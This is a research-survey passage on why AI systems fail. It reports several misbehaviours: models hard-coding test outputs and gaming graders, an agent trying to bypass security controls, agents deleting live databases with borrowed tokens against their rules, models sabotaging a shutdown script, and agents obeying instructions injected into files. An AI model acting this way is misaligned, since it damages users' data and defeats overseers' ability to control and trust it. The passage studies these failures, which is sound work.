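Bakshi and Bose used the simulator for predictions so that any failure would come from the scorer. The hopper was an exception, because its return fell from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search even when the planner used the true reward. At temperatures of 1 or lower, the hopper fell over before the end of the episode in most runs.

The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, while an episode lasts up to 200. A plan may gain reward over 20 steps and leave the robot in a position from which it will fall. Bakshi and Bose measure this with what they call the horizon gap:

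(Q − V) − (J(A) − J(U))

Here V is the true return for the rest of the episode if the robot follows the cloned policy, and Q is the return if it takes the planner's action first and then follows the cloned policy. J(A) and J(U) are the 20-step returns of the planner's plan and the cloned policy's plan. If the planner's plan has a 20-step return 5 higher than the cloned policy's plan, but its first action lowers the return over the rest of the episode by 25, the gap is −25 − 5 = −30, and the planner's calculation includes only the gain of 5.

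This is the study's clearest inference-time failure, since the reward was the true one and the predictions were accurate over the steps they covered. The 20-step return could be called a flawed proxy for the return of the whole episode, but the designers presumably chose it to limit the computation that planning required, not to express what they wanted from the robot. If every limit on a planner's lookahead counted as part of the specification, bad planning could never be a separate kind of failure.

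The hopper's return fell by 112 with the learned score and by 179 with the true reward, so its decline under the learned score is not evidence that the score was at fault. On the plate task, the true reward worked well under hard search, so the learned score did contribute to the failure there. But the plans that scored well were still an improvement over 20 steps and the loss came afterward, so the learned score and the short horizon caused the loss together.

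### When the feedback is wrong

An agent can also exploit a score without selection or weight changes. It acts, reads how well it did, and tries again, with each result added to its prompt. Researchers call the resulting failures in-context reward hacking. Suppose the office agent sees a gauge of free disk space after every action and has instructions to keep improving it. It may delete temporary files first and, as those run out, move on to files that people need, a side effect that the gauge does not measure.

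In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how language models respond to incorrect feedback. They took 184 programming problems with public tests and, for each problem, swapped the expected outputs of two tests so that no correct program could pass them. A model wrote a program, saw one public test it had failed, and revised the program, for up to eight rounds. The researchers graded each version with correct hidden tests.

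All six models tested got worse over the rounds, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both leading models in 2025. Claude's success rate kept falling, whereas with correct tests it had kept rising. GPT-5 tended to follow a wrong test in one round and undo the change in the next.

The harmful revisions fell into three main types. In hard coding, the model adds a special case that returns the expected output for the test it was shown. In logic overfitting, it changes a general rule to fit the wrong test. In semantic drift, it solves a different problem from the one in the instructions. Semantic drift was the most common type for most models, at 40 to 70 percent of cases.

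These types suggest different faults. A model that drifts seems to form a false belief about what the user wants, because the incorrect test leads it to conclude that it misread the problem. A model that hard-codes one output passes the test without solving the problem, as if passing were the goal. Both also involve a specification error, since tests are part of how a user tells a coding agent what to do.

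Training affected how often this happened. In one 8-billion-parameter model, harmful revisions rose from 229 to 855 after reinforcement learning, and cases of hard coding from 73 to 435. The reward was correct, since it measured the share of hidden tests passed. But the visible tests used in training were also correct, so satisfying them earned much the same reward as solving the problem. The old-files agent learned its wrong goal in the same way. When the researchers added examples with wrong tests to the training data, harmful revisions fell to 85 and cases of hard coding to 15.

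The model may have learned the goal of passing tests, or it may have had the right goal and learned to rely on tests, which is sensible when they are always right. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could warn the model that some tests may be wrong. A model whose goal is to solve the problem should then check each test against the instructions, while one whose goal is to pass tests has little reason to.

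### Searching for errors in the grader

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that some systems would deliberately look for flaws in their score. He imagined an AI with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training succeeds in making the actor pursue high grades, a plan that fools the grader serves the actor's goal as well as a plan that makes diamonds. A capable actor with a vast number of possible plans will eventually find one that fools the grader.

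Turner illustrated this with two children, one who cares about working hard and behaving well, and another who cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets better at predicting his mother's ratings, he discovers their flaws. For instance, his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Eventually he looks for whatever plan would get the highest rating. The first child also misjudges plans, but by his own values he gains nothing from doing so.

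Turner saw danger in making a plan's grade the aim, but did not object to grading plans as such. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grade to have a good afternoon.

Rohin Shah replied that the alternative has the same weakness. Developers who try to make an AI value diamonds directly may accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and it will then pursue pictures just as hard. He added that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't find its errors, and that developers could help by letting the grader see the reasoning behind each plan. Turner answered that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, because an agent does not search for errors in its own values, whereas an actor that wants high grades benefits from every error in the grader.

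Shah was not convinced, arguing that an AI that values diamonds and wants to make them more efficiently will consider allowing impurities, and must then decide how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency puts pressure on its concept of a diamond, much as the actor puts pressure on the grader. Wei Dai added that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into terrible ideas. Turner accepted that this happens and took it as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than expected.

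If Turner is right, the basic fault is that the system aims at the score at all, and improving the score does not address it. That would be a learned-goal error, or a design error if the developers intended it. Best-of-n is a weaker case because the model writes its n answers without regard to the scorer. It comes across the scorer's errors only by chance, and selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before. An actor that can predict the grader's ratings has no such limit, because it can construct an overrated plan directly.

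### The same flaw in weights, selection and prompts

Developers can use a score to update a system's weights, select among its outputs, or revise a prompt that it will use again. Wahi argues that all three can exploit the same error in a score. If a scorer gives too much credit for length, training makes the model wordier, selection picks the longest answers, and prompt revision adds an instruction to elaborate.

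Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to the prompt raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt had adopted wording that the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

How far each method can move a system from its starting point is a poor basis for ranking the three. Suppose a model gives three equally worthless answers with equal probability, and the scorer overrates the second. One method changes the probabilities to 70, 15 and 15 percent, and another changes them to 33, 40 and 27 percent. The first method moves the model more than 20 times as far in KL divergence, yet it produces the overrated answer less than half as often.

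Every case of exploiting a flawed score at inference time can be classed as a specification error, because the score rewards behavior the designers do not want, which is how specification error is defined. Wachi and colleagues' results support this view. When they swapped reward models, the same search over the same answers became more or less harmful depending on the scorer. By this argument, a scorer that would damage a model in training is the same kind of fault when a developer uses it to select answers.

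On the other hand, the three methods leave the error in different places and require different repairs. A developer can undo harmful selection immediately by lowering n, and can read a harmful prompt and restore the previous version. Harmful weights are hard to inspect and usually need more training. Selection also brings out errors that would almost never appear in ordinary use. Scorer A in the five-answer example improves the results at n = 8 and ruins them at n = 1,000, so a developer can't tell from the flaw alone whether the system will do harm.

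The earlier test for a failure's origin, changing one link to see whether the harm goes away, gives two answers in the drawer experiment. Replacing the learned score with the true reward prevents the failure, and so does searching gently. But correcting the score works better. Hard search with the true reward earned 1,090, while gentle search with the learned score earned 851, less than the cloned policy earned without planning. Limiting the search avoids the consequences of a bad score but gives up most of the benefit of searching. That is a reason to call the drawer failure a specification error that inference-time search exposed. By the same reasoning, the hopper failure belongs in the third category, because correcting the score did not prevent it.

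Where an error occurs still matters in practice, because errors can move from one stage to another. A revised prompt may make an exploit more common, selection may then favor it, and developers may train on the selected answers. After that training, the exploit is in the weights, and lowering n will no longer remove it.

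## What goes wrong when language-model agents plan and use tools?

The robot planners in the drawer and Metaworld experiments used explicit scores, so researchers could check how each planner rated a plan that worked. Language-model agents that handle files, databases and websites usually choose their actions without a score that anyone can inspect. Researchers mostly diagnose these agents' failures from their trajectories, the records of what they read, wrote and did.

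### Errors around the loop

An agent works in a loop, and errors can occur at every stage. On each pass, it reads its context (the instructions, its earlier steps and its tools' results), plans, calls a tool, interprets the result, and either continues or stops.

An agent can overlook a fact while reading, or fail to notice that one is missing. One database task in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". An agent that guesses a threshold will probably get the count wrong. In another task, GPT-5.4 made an error in its plan. It had to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

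Tool calls can go wrong even when the plan is sensible. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded a PDF to one location and then tried to open a nonexistent file at another. Agents can also misread results. In another of the paper's examples, a shopping agent said 11 T-shirt options were available, although the shop's data contradicted this. An agent can also stop too early, keep going after the job is done, or submit work it has reason to think is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that a database task was impossible and submitted an empty result anyway.

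The damage often appears at a later step than the error, as it did with the wrong-folder agent.

### Four ways to label a failed run

Barke and colleagues read 170 failed runs by agents doing jobs such as serving retail customers, diagnosing faults in cloud services, writing software and searching the web. They marked every error in each run and identified the critical one, the earliest error from which the agent never recovered. They sorted these critical errors into nine categories developed from the runs. Three people independently labeled 30 of the runs, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement is high, but all 30 runs came from the three groups that the researchers had used to develop the categories.

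Choosing the critical error takes judgment. For the run with the PDF, an older dataset lists step 3, where a browsing agent could not access the documents. Barke and colleagues chose step 33, where the agent tried to open the wrong file, because the system had recovered from the first problem by handing the job to a different agent.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, examined plans before they were carried out. They gave 12 models 4,209 planning cases and used a language model to compare each answer with a reference and check for six types of error. They had defined these types by inspecting failures, which a language model helped them group. They acknowledge that the judging model may be biased or occasionally mistaken. The labels seem to identify faults that matter, since plans improved when agents revised them after one round of criticism based on the six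 types. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, these revisions raised GPT-4o's average reward from 0.56 to 0.63, and two other models also improved.

Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured information in 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human about it. With full information, four leading models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 5 to 39 percent. A language model then sorted more than 3,600 failed runs into failures of tool use, logic and alignment. Its kappa of 0.928 measures only how consistently it labeled the same runs a second time, so it could have repeated the same mistakes. People checked random samples of its labels and refined the rules until they saw no systematic disagreement.

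Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, inserted faults of ten chosen types into successful runs, checked the results by hand and kept 303 runs. They therefore know what caused each failure, which researchers can only infer for natural failures, but their dataset cannot show how common each type is. Their diagnostic program included the right type among its answers for 42 to 46 percent of the runs, compared with 18 to 21 percent for language models given the whole trajectory and the list of types. This is a reason for caution about the two studies that relied on a language model's labels, although the models in those studies used different categories and, in Sun and colleagues' case, had a reference answer.

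| Study | Material | Who assigned the labels | Label for a misunderstood goal | Labels for a right goal badly pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | People | Intent–plan misalignment | Plan adherence failure, misinterpreted tool output and others |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers to 4,209 planning cases | A language model with a reference answer | Goal understanding error | Constraint, logic or tool-use error and others |
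| Trinh and colleagues | Over 3,600 failed runs | A language model, with human spot checks | Alignment failure | Logic or tool-use failure |
| Bi and colleagues | 303 runs with inserted faults | The researchers, who chose and checked the faults | None; "instruction unfollowing" is closest | Overlooked context, action that contradicts reasoning and others |

### Wrong goal or poor method?

Barke and colleagues give the most explicit test for telling a misunderstood goal from a badly pursued one. Their checklist requires whoever labels a run to state the user's goal and then decide whether "the agent's intent and end goal match that goal". If they match, and the agent had the information it needed but departed from the required steps, the run is labeled a failure to follow the plan. If the agent misunderstood the goal or a key constraint, the label is "intent–plan misalignment".

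Elsewhere, however, the paper describes intent–plan misalignment as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent. That description covers an agent that understands the goal but picks a bad strategy, which the checklist excludes. The annotations have the same ambiguity. In one run, the annotators repeatedly applied the label to a coordinating agent that tried to get information by email, on the stated grounds that email was not a good strategy. A poor choice of method does not show that the agent misunderstood what the user wanted. High agreement between annotators does not solve this problem, because people can agree on how to apply a label that mixes two faults.

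Even used this broadly, the label was uncommon. Barke and colleagues' percentages work out to 13 of the 170 runs, while the agent misinterpreted a tool's output in 52 and did not follow its instructions or plan in 41. In Sun and colleagues' tests of complete plans, misunderstanding the goal was the rarest of the six errors for every model. It affected 0.3 percent of GPT-5's plans and 7.8 percent of the worst model's, while constraint violations affected 16 to 50 percent.

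These low rates depend partly on the definitions. For complete plans, Sun and colleagues count a goal error only when a plan reflects a fundamental misunderstanding of the user's main intent. A plan that gets one requirement wrong probably counts as a constraint violation. Trinh and colleagues use a broader category, alignment failures, which includes pursuing the wrong objective but also inventing facts, submitting work despite evidence that it is wrong, and changing failing tests instead of fixing the code. Even with this broader definition, their judge found fewer alignment failures (82) than logic failures (391) in database tasks without the tool for asking questions.

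The boundary Trinh and colleagues draw is also unclear for false beliefs. They define a logic failure as reasoning incorrectly from correct premises, yet its most common subtype is reasoning from a wrong belief. In one run, GPT-5.4 had information that a column did not exist in the database but built its query on that column anyway. They classify this as fabrication, a type of alignment failure, but the run could also be read as a false belief about the database.

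The mentorship-badge run can be labeled differently under different classifications. Trinh and colleagues classify it as an alignment failure because the agent changed the goal at the outset. It would more likely be a violated constraint under Sun and colleagues' definitions, and it would be a failure to follow instructions under Bi and colleagues'. The label on Barke and colleagues' checklist depends on whether GPT-5.4 misunderstood the request or understood it and left a word out, which may not be clear from the trajectory.

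### Missing what the project already shows

An experiment can get closer to the cause by changing what the agent knows. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with requests from users who only partly understand their own problem. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

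The researchers built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each task had five requirements. The opening request covered at most two, and the agent could discover the rest from the project's code, records or behavior. When the request spelled out every requirement, eight leading models completed 61 to 83 percent of the tasks. With the partial request, they completed 3 to 28 percent on the first attempt. The models could therefore often do the work but failed to find out what it involved.

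Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed episodes from 12 models and gave each one a main cause. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about the true requirements:

- In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.
- In 21, it ran a check that printed the violation, but never fixed the problem.
- In 11, it repaired the particular case the user had complained about and left the underlying rule unmet.
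- In 10, it acted on the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the question.

Another 24 episodes ended in a breakdown, such as endlessly repeating the same tool call, and small Qwen and Gemma models accounted for 14 of these. In the last 4, a repair broke something that had been working.

The audit describes what agents did with the evidence but not why. An agent that prints a violation and does not fix it may have failed to register the message, or may have registered it and given it no weight. Another result favors the first explanation. After a failed attempt, a simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a double charge. The leading models left 40 percent of these reported problems unfixed in both of the next two attempts. For 84 percent of those unfixed problems, however, the same model met the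 requirement when the original request stated it. The models evidently acted on most of these requirements once they had identified them.

Agents met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer requirements on the first attempt when the prompt told them to take the request as the complete specification than when it told them to treat the request as evidence. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt. Agents still missed some requirements under the better prompt, which looks more like a failure to draw the right conclusions from the project.

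One could still say that the agent in the checkout example had the wrong goal, since it aimed to add a retry module and the owner needed each order charged once. Whether that is right depends on whether "goal" means the agent's goal for this task or its general goal of serving the user. The same is true of the assistant that deleted everything on a user's desktop.

### Doing the task and something extra

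An agent can also understand the task, complete it, and do things nobody asked for. Mavali, Pape and colleagues measured this in *No More, No Less* (May 2026), using 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They removed a necessary detail from each request and put it in a file or a command's output that the agent would normally read, next to an unrelated instruction, such as one to create a marker file.

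They calculated a task alignment score, T = U × R. U is how often the agent solved the task after seeing the missing detail, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request. R is how often the agent ignored the unrelated instruction after seeing it. GPT-5.5 had the highest U of the ten models, at 85 percent, but an R of only 27 percent, so its T was 23 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 had a U of 77 percent and an R of 94 percent, for a T of 72 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an R of only 12 percent and a T of 9 percent.

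Capability predicted these scores poorly. GPT-5.5 solved 73 percent of the original tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70 percent, but their alignment scores differed by 49 points. Qwen-3.6-35B solved only 31 percent and had the second-highest T, at 37 percent. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two published figures is 0.34. Without Claude Opus 4.7 it is −0.30, and with so few models neither value is clearly different from zero.

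Agents most often failed by following both the useful detail and the unrelated instruction. Such an agent might have believed that the user wanted both, or training might have taught it to obey any instruction it encounters. As with the old-files agent, a correction would help separate these explanations, here by telling the agent that the user did not want the unrelated instruction carried out. The extra actions were harmless by design, so the experiment does not show how often these models would obey a harmful instruction. Indiscriminate caution would not fix the problem, because defenses that made agents ignore the unrelated instructions often made them ignore the details they needed as well.

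Mavali and colleagues also cite an internal case from OpenAI in which a coding agent got an "Access is denied" error while working on a legitimate task. Its developers expected it to accept the limit and look for another way. Instead, the agent inferred that security controls might be blocking its progress and tried to bypass them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, met a similar obstacle and deleted the company's live database. Most of what is public about the agent's steps comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who published an account the next day and also blamed the companies that supplied the coding tool and the cloud service.

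The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

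The agent sent a single command to delete the volume that held the live customer data, and Railway's system executed it without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so the command deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent apparently believed, falsely, that deleting the volume would affect only the staging environment. If so, its error resembles the wrong-folder agent's, and knowing that the volume held live data would probably have stopped it. But a false belief would explain only part of its behavior. Even if the volume had held only test data, the agent would still have used a token meant for another purpose to do something irreversible that nobody had requested.

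That also makes disregard of instructions a plausible diagnosis. The agent had rules against taking destructive actions unless the user explicitly requested them. It may have overlooked them, misjudged whether they applied, or given them less weight than finishing the job. Only the last suggests a wrongly learned goal, but Barke and colleagues' category for failing to follow instructions could cover all three.

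A security engineer might consider the excess permissions the main cause. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed or wanted, and a confirmation step might have too. The permissions therefore explain why the agent's mistake did so much damage, but not what was wrong with the agent.

Changing any one of these conditions might have saved the database, so the test of changing a single link does not identify one cause. One public incident provides only one run, and investigators could learn more by rerunning the agent many times in a copy of the system. In some runs they would label the volume as live data, and in others they would repeat the rule against destructive actions just before the command. If the label stopped the deletions and the reminder did not, the false belief would be the better explanation.

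Two other deletions seem to differ in their causes. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while the investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. The obvious first suspicion is that the agent disregarded his instruction. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, let Claude Code manage cloud systems through Terraform, a program that creates and removes infrastructure according to a written description. The agent had a description that included the live course platform. While trying to clean up duplicates, it ran a command that destroyed the platform and its database. This looks more like a false belief about what the command covered. Grigorev accepted much of the blame for relying on the agent too heavily, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data.

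### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Readers could easily take this as a confession from the only party that knew what had happened.

The agent wrote its admission of fault afterwards, in answer to a question from someone who had just lost a database. The conversation already contained the command, the rules and the result, which is enough for a language model to compose a plausible admission. The model may be able to use traces of its earlier processing as it rereads the conversation, but nothing ensures that it reports them accurately.

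The confession also fits more than one diagnosis. Let C be the confession, B the hypothesis that a false belief caused the deletion, and D the hypothesis that the agent knowingly disregarded its rules. Then

P(B | C) / P(D | C) = [P(C | B) / P(C | D)] × [P(B) / P(D)]

If the agent would write much the same confession in either case, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and the confession barely changes the odds. The agent mentions both a wrong guess and broken rules, but its confession does not establish which led to the command.

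Such statements can be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried it and it worked. Investigators can still use a confession to find things to check, such as whether the agent ever looked up what the volume contained. They could also give the PocketOS record to a model that had no part in the incident and ask it to explain the deletion as if it had been the agent. If it wrote a similar confession, that would show that the agent could have written the original without any special knowledge of what caused the deletion.

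## Does random variation between runs mark an inference-time failure?

Investigators who can rerun an agent many times can also see how much its behavior varies. An agent with the wrong goal might make the same error every time, while an agent that loses track of a sound plan might fail differently from run to run. If so, errors that vary between runs would be a sign of inference-time failure.

There is some reason to expect random variation between runs to mark an inference-time failure. A system that is good at pursuing a wrong goal will usually have a best way to achieve it and little reason to do anything else, whereas a system that makes a mistake in execution need not repeat it on the next run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by behaving erratically.

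### Bias, variance and error incoherence

Suppose a system should answer 10. If x is its answer on one run and m is its average answer over many runs, then

average of (x − 10)² = (m − 10)² + average of (x − m)²

The left side is the squared error. On the right, the squared bias measures how far the average answer is from the target, and the variance measures how far individual answers are from that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the squared error.

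| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 and 14 in turn | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 in turn | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate but have opposite scores. A system that alternates between 9.9 and 10.1 also scores 1, though it is almost exactly right, because the score measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the total error.

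Statisticians traditionally measure variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each language model's weights fixed and varied the random sampling during text generation and, on some tasks, the worked examples in the prompt. The variation therefore arose at inference time, but a flaw from training could still have caused an error.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

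The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The researchers ran it in the summer of 2025 on models released earlier that year, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The tested models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed real software problems (SWE-bench), and responded to questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers mainly used a logarithmic version of the split for multiple-choice questions, and squared error on each automatic test for software. Some safety questions had no fixed answer to measure bias against, so for those the researchers measured only how much the responses varied in meaning.

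When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned on average, error incoherence rose with length across all the tasks and leading models. On the software problems, it also rose with the number of actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, they split each question's samples at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer half had much higher error incoherence but about the same accuracy.

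This comparison holds the question fixed, but one critic suggested that a long plausible argument can support more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. Longer reasoning could also be the result of a bad start rather than the cause of the errors. *Re²* (2026) reports that among 128 responses to each problem, longer responses were less accurate. It proposes that a model that starts badly tends to write more and rarely recovers.

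One of Hägele and colleagues' results also suggests that longer reasoning does not itself cause the scatter. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning directly made errors less consistent, incoherence should have risen.

Later evidence on length is indirect. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the explanations of agents that had failed. Contradictions appeared in 0.43 percent of the explanations with the fewest reasoning words, such as "because" and "if", and in 1.89 percent of those with the most. The correlation between reasoning words and contradictions was only 0.04, and the contradictions were within single explanations, not between runs.

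### Do larger models become less consistent?

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Incoherence also rose with size on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM accused the researchers of selective emphasis. For Gemma 3, error incoherence fell as model size increased on four of five question groups. One of the researchers replied that the relationship was complex, and that the results showed only that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent.

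Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a deeper problem when they reanalyzed the study's data. When each sample is a single letter, the logarithmic measure is roughly

answers that differ from the model's most common answer / wrong answers

A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is right once scores 0.125.

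This can make a model look less consistent as it improves. Suppose a weak model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and gets the other five right eight times out of ten. Ten of its 100 answers differ from its usual answer to the question and 60 are wrong, so its error incoherence is 10/60, or 0.17. A stronger model gives the same wrong answer every time on one question, gets five right nine times out of ten, and gets four right every time. Five of its answers differ from its usual answer and 15 are wrong, so its error incoherence is 5/15, or 0.33, which is twice the weak model's even though its answers vary less.

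Hägele and colleagues had noted that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error incoherence, so the measure is working as defined. But it doesn't show whether larger models change their answers more often. To test that, Graham and colleagues tried four other measures, including how often two samples disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. The same was true on GPQA. Their reanalysis did not test the finding about reasoning length.

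### Small networks that learned to optimize

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment to distinguish aiming at the wrong goal from pursuing the right goal badly. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the average end point to the lowest point, and variance was the spread of the end points. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

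The networks always produced their most probable output, so this spread came from different starting points, not from repeated runs. A network might get stuck in the same wrong place every time it started from a given point, but if other starting points led to errors in other directions, these repeatable failures would still count as variance.

RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability and was not evidence of a different goal. One of the researchers replied that lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way, and asked what distinction RobertM meant. The distinction may not matter for predicting behavior, but the three-way division depends on it, because a system that cannot reach the right goal and a system that pursues a different one may miss by the same amount.

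### A disputed word and a disputed forecast

Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They concluded that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals was relatively more important as a result, because a system can still consistently pursue a bad goal its developers trained into it.

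RobertM argued that the study relied on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" to support conclusions about a technical score. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot keep to a plan. By the study's measure, a nearly perfect system can be highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same output is coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, though the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In the same reply, the researcher acknowledged that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

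Another reply defended the forecast, arguing that if a system's errors are mostly variance, any unwanted goal it pursues should at least not be consistent from run to run. A system that schemed against its developers would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But as RobertM pointed out to a different commenter, such a system might look friendly while researchers were measuring it. Its measured errors would then be ordinary slips, possibly well scattered, and researchers could learn nothing from them about its plans.

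### Scattered errors from wrong goals, repeated errors from right ones

Hägele and colleagues divided bias into two parts, the gap between the intended objective and the training objective, and the gap between the training objective and the model's average behavior. Suppose the intended answer is 10, training rewards 12, and the system's average answer is 14, so each gap is 2. The first gap is a specification error. The second could be a learned-goal error, if the system aims at 14, but it could also come from a system that aims at 12 and always misreads its instruments by 2.

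The office agents show the same problem. Score a run 1 if the agent deletes needed files and 0 if it does not, and let q be the share of runs with a loss. The target is 0, so the squared error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q − q². For any q above zero,

error incoherence = (q − q²) / q = 1 − q

For this kind of harm, then, the measure depends only on how often the harm happens.

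| Agent | Fault | Runs with a loss | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-files agent that always finds the old contracts | Wrong goal | 100% | 0 |
| Old-files agent that usually fails to open the archive | Wrong goal | 20% | 0.8 |
| Wrong-folder agent whose command to change folders always fails | False belief | 100% | 0 |
| Wrong-folder agent whose command occasionally fails | False belief | 20% | 0.8 |

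The formula also applies to each automatic test in the study's software tasks. A test's error incoherence equals the share of runs that pass it, so if a model fails a test once in 30 runs, the error incoherence is 0.97, whatever caused the failure.

Repeated errors under an apparently correct goal also occur in practice. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each. The questions required combining facts from several documents. An error counted as consistent when an agent's most common answer was wrong and its runs followed no more than two different sequences of actions. By this standard, 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were consistent, compared with 25 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The share of consistent errors is probably somewhat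 too high, because about 30 percent of the consistent errors on hard questions were correct answers that the scoring program did not recognize. Nothing about the task suggests that the agents had a goal other than answering the question.

Software tools can make an error even more repeatable. *ReFlect* (2026) reports that two models, when reasoning directly, gave the same wrong answer on all three runs for about 21 percent of the problems they got wrong. With a method that passed problems to a code tool, the share rose to 31 percent for one model and 25 percent for the other, because the same faulty code always returns the same result.

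The opposite mismatch appears in models that researchers train to misbehave. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When they asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave one. They asked 175 questions in all, chosen so that contradictions would be hard to attribute to unclear wording or indifference. The insecure-code model's answers varied as much as if they were split evenly among about 2.4 positions per question, compared with 1.06 for unmodified leading models.

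Researchers use such models as stand-ins for systems with bad goals, but this one may not have a stable goal. It also scored 16 points lower than the original on a mathematics test, so some of the variation may come from lost ability. We can't tell from the contradictions alone which explanation is right.

Random variation between runs can even start with the specification. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks. The sabotage largely stopped when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. If behavior varied because the models interpreted the unclear prompt differently from run to run, the remedy was to clarify the instructions.

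### What repeated runs can diagnose

Error incoherence does indicate whether trying again is likely to help. For harms that either happen or don't, it is the probability that an independent rerun of a randomly chosen failure would succeed. Hägele and colleagues also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting the accounts.

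Repeated runs can also show where to look for a fault. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes a company's document-search system that answered 739 questions ten times each. Most differences between runs began when the system planned what to retrieve. Comparing runs identifies the unstable step but not why it is unstable, and would miss any step that goes wrong the same way every time.

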